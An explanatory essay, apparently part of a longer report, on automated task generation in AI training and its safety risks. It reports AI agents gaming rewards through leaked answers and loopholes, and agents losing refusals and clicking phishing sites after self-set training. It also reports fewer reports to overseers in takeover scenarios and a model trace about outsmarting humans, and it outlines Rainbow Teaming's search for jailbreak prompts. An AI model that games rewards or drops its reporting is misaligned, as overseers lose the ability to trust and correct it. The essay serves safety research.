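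A laboratory could also sensibly keep buying inexpensive human tasks when generated ones are almost as good, because the price of a task can be a small part of the total cost of using it. Mechanize estimates that a $200 task costs $2,600 once computing is included. Replacing it with a nearly free task saves less than 8%, so the replacement is worth using only if the model learns at least 92% as much from it. Replacing a $2,000 task saves about 45%, so the replacement would be good value even if the model learned only 60% as much. These figures assume that both tasks need the same amount of computing, and Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that cheap tasks are poor value.

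One person's design work goes furthest in mathematics and puzzles, where a well-designed verifier can check any number of problems. It doesn't go as far in office work. A finance professional knows which warning signs matter in a company's accounts, and some of that knowledge may never have been written down for a language model to learn. AI companies that hire such professionals to write tasks are paying for their knowledge of the job as well as their labour.

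How long AI companies will need people to design tasks depends partly on how well models generalize. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a pessimistic scenario in which models become extremely good at whatever people put into an environment but remain unreliable elsewhere. Companies would then need new environments for each kind of work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization in practice.

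## What safety problems arise when nobody designs the tasks?

Automating task design removes a person who would have checked the tasks. A finance professional who writes a training task has read it, and may notice if it rewards the wrong behaviour. SPADE's designer model generated 3,310 games in one run, far more than its researchers are likely to have read closely.

### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that researchers value open-ended processes because they produce unforeseen results, but that this also makes the results hard to predict or limit.

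Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three goals that can differ. The *ideal objective* is what the researcher wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the agents it produces pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first two are close, since a researcher who wants a walker to move forward can reward forward speed. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are more of a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the researcher to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

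Their main example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control. They see some good in this, because much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans do not try to have as many descendants as possible. An agent that outgrew its training incentives might likewise be better than them. This is limited comfort, because humans judge the outcome by the values they ended up with, while the developer of an open-ended system would be in the position of evolution, whose incentives humans outgrew.

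The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecosystem and did not control the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring predictability directly, by copying a search partway through, continuing the copies with different random seeds and seeing how far they diverge. They offer "few confident recommendations".

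Hughes and colleagues add that people may fail to understand what a system creates, that society may adapt too slowly, and that parts that are safe on their own may interact badly. Under their definition, an open-ended system must remain learnable for its observer, so a system that people can no longer follow is no longer open-ended for them. They conclude that keeping people informed is part of making the system useful. This gives developers only a limited incentive to do so, since a company can profit from a drug without understanding why it works.

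Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a more formal argument. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from an artifact A, and ε the most harm that is acceptable. A safety check at time t can fail because

Rₜ(A′) ≤ ε for an artifact A′ that appears soon, but Rₜ(A″) > ε for a later artifact A″

A reviewer who approves this month's tasks learns little about whether next year's will be safe. Sheth and colleagues connect this to the novelty condition, which guarantees that some later artifact will be harder to predict. But an unpredictable artifact, such as an unforeseen maze, can be harmless. The novelty condition also describes an observer who has stopped learning, and one who keeps watching should get better at predicting. The argument is therefore a stronger case for continual monitoring than for the claim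 that these systems are beyond control.

They also propose a trilemma in which improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must worsen the third. They do not prove this, but they illustrate it with a fast-growing collection of add-on skills for AI agents, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The trilemma may not always hold, since a quicker safety check, for example, could improve both speed and safety without reducing novelty.

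### Flaws in rewards that nobody inspects

Reward flaws are common even in tasks that researchers inspect. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks, in which agents searched for ways to cheat and found them in 323 tasks, or 16%. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model across 147 environments and reports several kinds of reward hack, including leaked reference answers, solutions that the agent could recover from the environment, and tasks where a constant answer earned some reward.

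A generator that selects tasks by success rate offers some protection, because a game like SPADE's car dispute loses its value once the agent always uses the shortcut. But if the agent is still discovering the shortcut and finds it in half its attempts, the game has a success rate of one half and therefore the highest possible learnability. The generator would then favour that game until the agent had thoroughly learned to cheat at it.

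It is unclear how much damage such flaws do. The same audit paper cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems, where leaky tests changed performance on unseen problems by only 0.20 points. But a score on programming problems may not reveal a habit of looking for loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

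### What a curriculum teaches by accident

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Absolute Zero, the system that sets itself Python puzzles, before and after training. Every model became less safe on tests that included harmful requests. The researchers then repeated the training on two models for 200 steps, testing every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The decline did not require harmful content in the puzzles.

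SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising on tasks it generates from its own failures. In tests, the original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites.

These comparisons use the same models before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of self-set tasks from the effect of any long training that leaves out safety. Training on human-written puzzles might have had the same effect. The Absolute Zero models were also base models, which have not had the safety training that chatbots receive, so they had less safe behavior to lose. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

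A curriculum can also weaken a behaviour by never rewarding it. Zarov and colleagues trained teams of up to nine copies of a model, using PLR to choose among tasks. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but their reports to human overseers declined in two of three test scenarios, which involved an AI takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. People can add tasks in which the agent should stop and tell someone, but choosing tasks by learnability doesn't favour these tasks.

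### Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment"

The best-known warning sign from self-set tasks is a few lines of reasoning that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 generated at step 132 of Absolute Zero training. They contained a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function, with the stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues, who published the lines, called this an "uh-oh moment".

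The context makes the model's output less alarming. The model was acting as proposer, and it was instructed to write a puzzle that a "test subject" would find hard to solve, as a kind of IQ test. Its task was more or less to outsmart the reader, though the model added the contempt for humans itself.

One trace can't show that the model had a lasting goal, that it would act on one, or that self-play produced the idea. Researchers could test whether self-play was responsible by giving the Llama model from before self-play the same instructions many times and counting similar remarks. Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" from the model in training. At 384 responses per training batch, it had produced about 50,000 by step 132, so a few strange ones would not be surprising.

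The trace shows a gap in the system's checks. Absolute Zero rejects programs that use certain risky software packages, but it does not check the reasoning behind those programs. A model could write much worse reasoning and still earn full reward for a valid puzzle.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to the corner rather than the cheese, and nobody will notice until the cheese is somewhere else. A person designing the mazes might spot this pattern, but an automatic maze generator can introduce patterns that nobody chose or knows about.

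*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether regret-based training could prevent this. If the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner succeeds 99.9% of the time, so training for the highest average score does little to correct this habit. But the mouse's regret on the unusual maze is as high as it can be, so a teacher that selects mazes for high regret should choose that one repeatedly.

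The researchers proved a version of this for training that stops within a small margin ε of the best possible result. If the share of revealing levels is no larger than ε, training for average score can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal completely. However, an agent trained to within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. This guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level.

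They then tried three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels:

| Environment | Intended goal | Goal the agent may learn | Revealing levels needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

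In Cheese in the Corner, robust PLR and ACCEL both taught the intended goal when only 1% of levels were revealing. When ACCEL was given the true regret, it succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But the researchers got the true regret from a separate program that solved every maze, which is rarely possible outside such simple worlds.

Each method failed when revealing levels were too rare for the teacher to find and reuse. ACCEL could succeed even when the original set had none, but only if its random edits could create them.

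The other failure was in Keys and Chests. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests. The levels that exposed the problem had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that had learned to hoard keys wasted time collecting keys it didn't need. The teacher estimated regret as the best score so far minus the current average. With so few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so the estimate stayed low and the teacher undersampled these levels. ACCEL did worse than random sampling. Rutherford and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in regret estimates. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate that they report is better at identifying challenging levels, and Keys and Chests would be a good test of it.

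The method also depends on a correct reward in the revealing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, which could be a serious problem when the reward is generated. If an unusual level has a loophole worth a high score, an agent that doesn't exploit it has high regret there, because it could be earning more. A regret-seeking teacher would then keep returning to that level until the agent learned to exploit the loophole. So regret-based training could correct a wrong goal that comes from a lack of variety, but make matters worse when the reward itself is wrong.

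### Searching for weaknesses on purpose

Unpredictable output helps when looking for a model's faults before someone else finds them. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies open-ended search to prompts that cause a language model to respond unsafely. It stores them in a grid whose axes might be the type of risk, such as criminal planning, and the style of attack. The program repeatedly takes a stored prompt, has a language model rewrite it for another cell, and keeps the new version if it works better than the one already there.

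The grid keeps the search from producing only variations on one successful trick. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that it also provides stepping stones, because a prompt that works for one type of risk may work for another after a small change. Developers can then train the model to respond safely to all the prompts collected.

People choose the grid's categories in advance, so the grid has no cell for a kind of weakness that nobody thought of. The search also needs a lot of computation and is poorly suited to finding a prompt for one particular behaviour. *Rainbow Teaming* presents its prompts as a complement to human-written ones. Sheth and colleagues accept this use as a benefit of open-ended methods, but argue that it doesn't make other open-ended systems safe. Rainbow Teaming is easier to control than most of them because it produces only text and people have fixed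 the categories.

### Which safeguards have researchers tried?

| Safeguard | Use so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People review tasks or results | Widespread | Rare flaws escape a small sample |
| Limits on what tasks may contain | Simple filters | They block only dangers that someone foresaw |
| Automatic attacks on the reward checker | Several research projects | A stronger agent may find other flaws |
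| Fixed tests outside training | Several research projects | They cover only known kinds of failure |
| Overseers that adapt along with the system | Mostly a proposal | The overseer could drift too |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that people still audit the outcomes in nearly all of them, even where a program supplies the training signal. Reviewing the tasks themselves is harder. If 1% of a generator's tasks have a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of the flawed ones. The audit that found 323 exploitable tasks used agents to search all 1,968 tasks and had people check 49 environments, which is probably a better use of people's time than reading tasks at random.

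Absolute Zero's list of banned packages is a basic limit on the task space. More ambitious limits remain largely untested in open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that is known to be safe, or capping how much each new artifact may differ from the last. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark in which a search must find good examples for a list of desirable categories without ever producing a good example from a forbidden list. This would measure how much a given limit reduces creativity.

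Other projects look for flaws in the reward checker before an agent can exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests a checker before training begins, for example by looking for incorrect code that it accepts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* repairs checkers automatically, then tests them against stronger agents that were not used to make the repairs. Both methods suit generated tasks because they need little human work per task.

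*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests agents by planting known loopholes in an environment, so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used one. An agent that avoids the planted loopholes may still use others.

Sheth and colleagues want safety tests to change along with the system, since a fixed test will miss new kinds of behaviour. But a changing test makes it hard to tell whether the agent has become less safe or the test has become harder. Shao and colleagues could detect a gradual decline over 200 steps because they used the same test every time.
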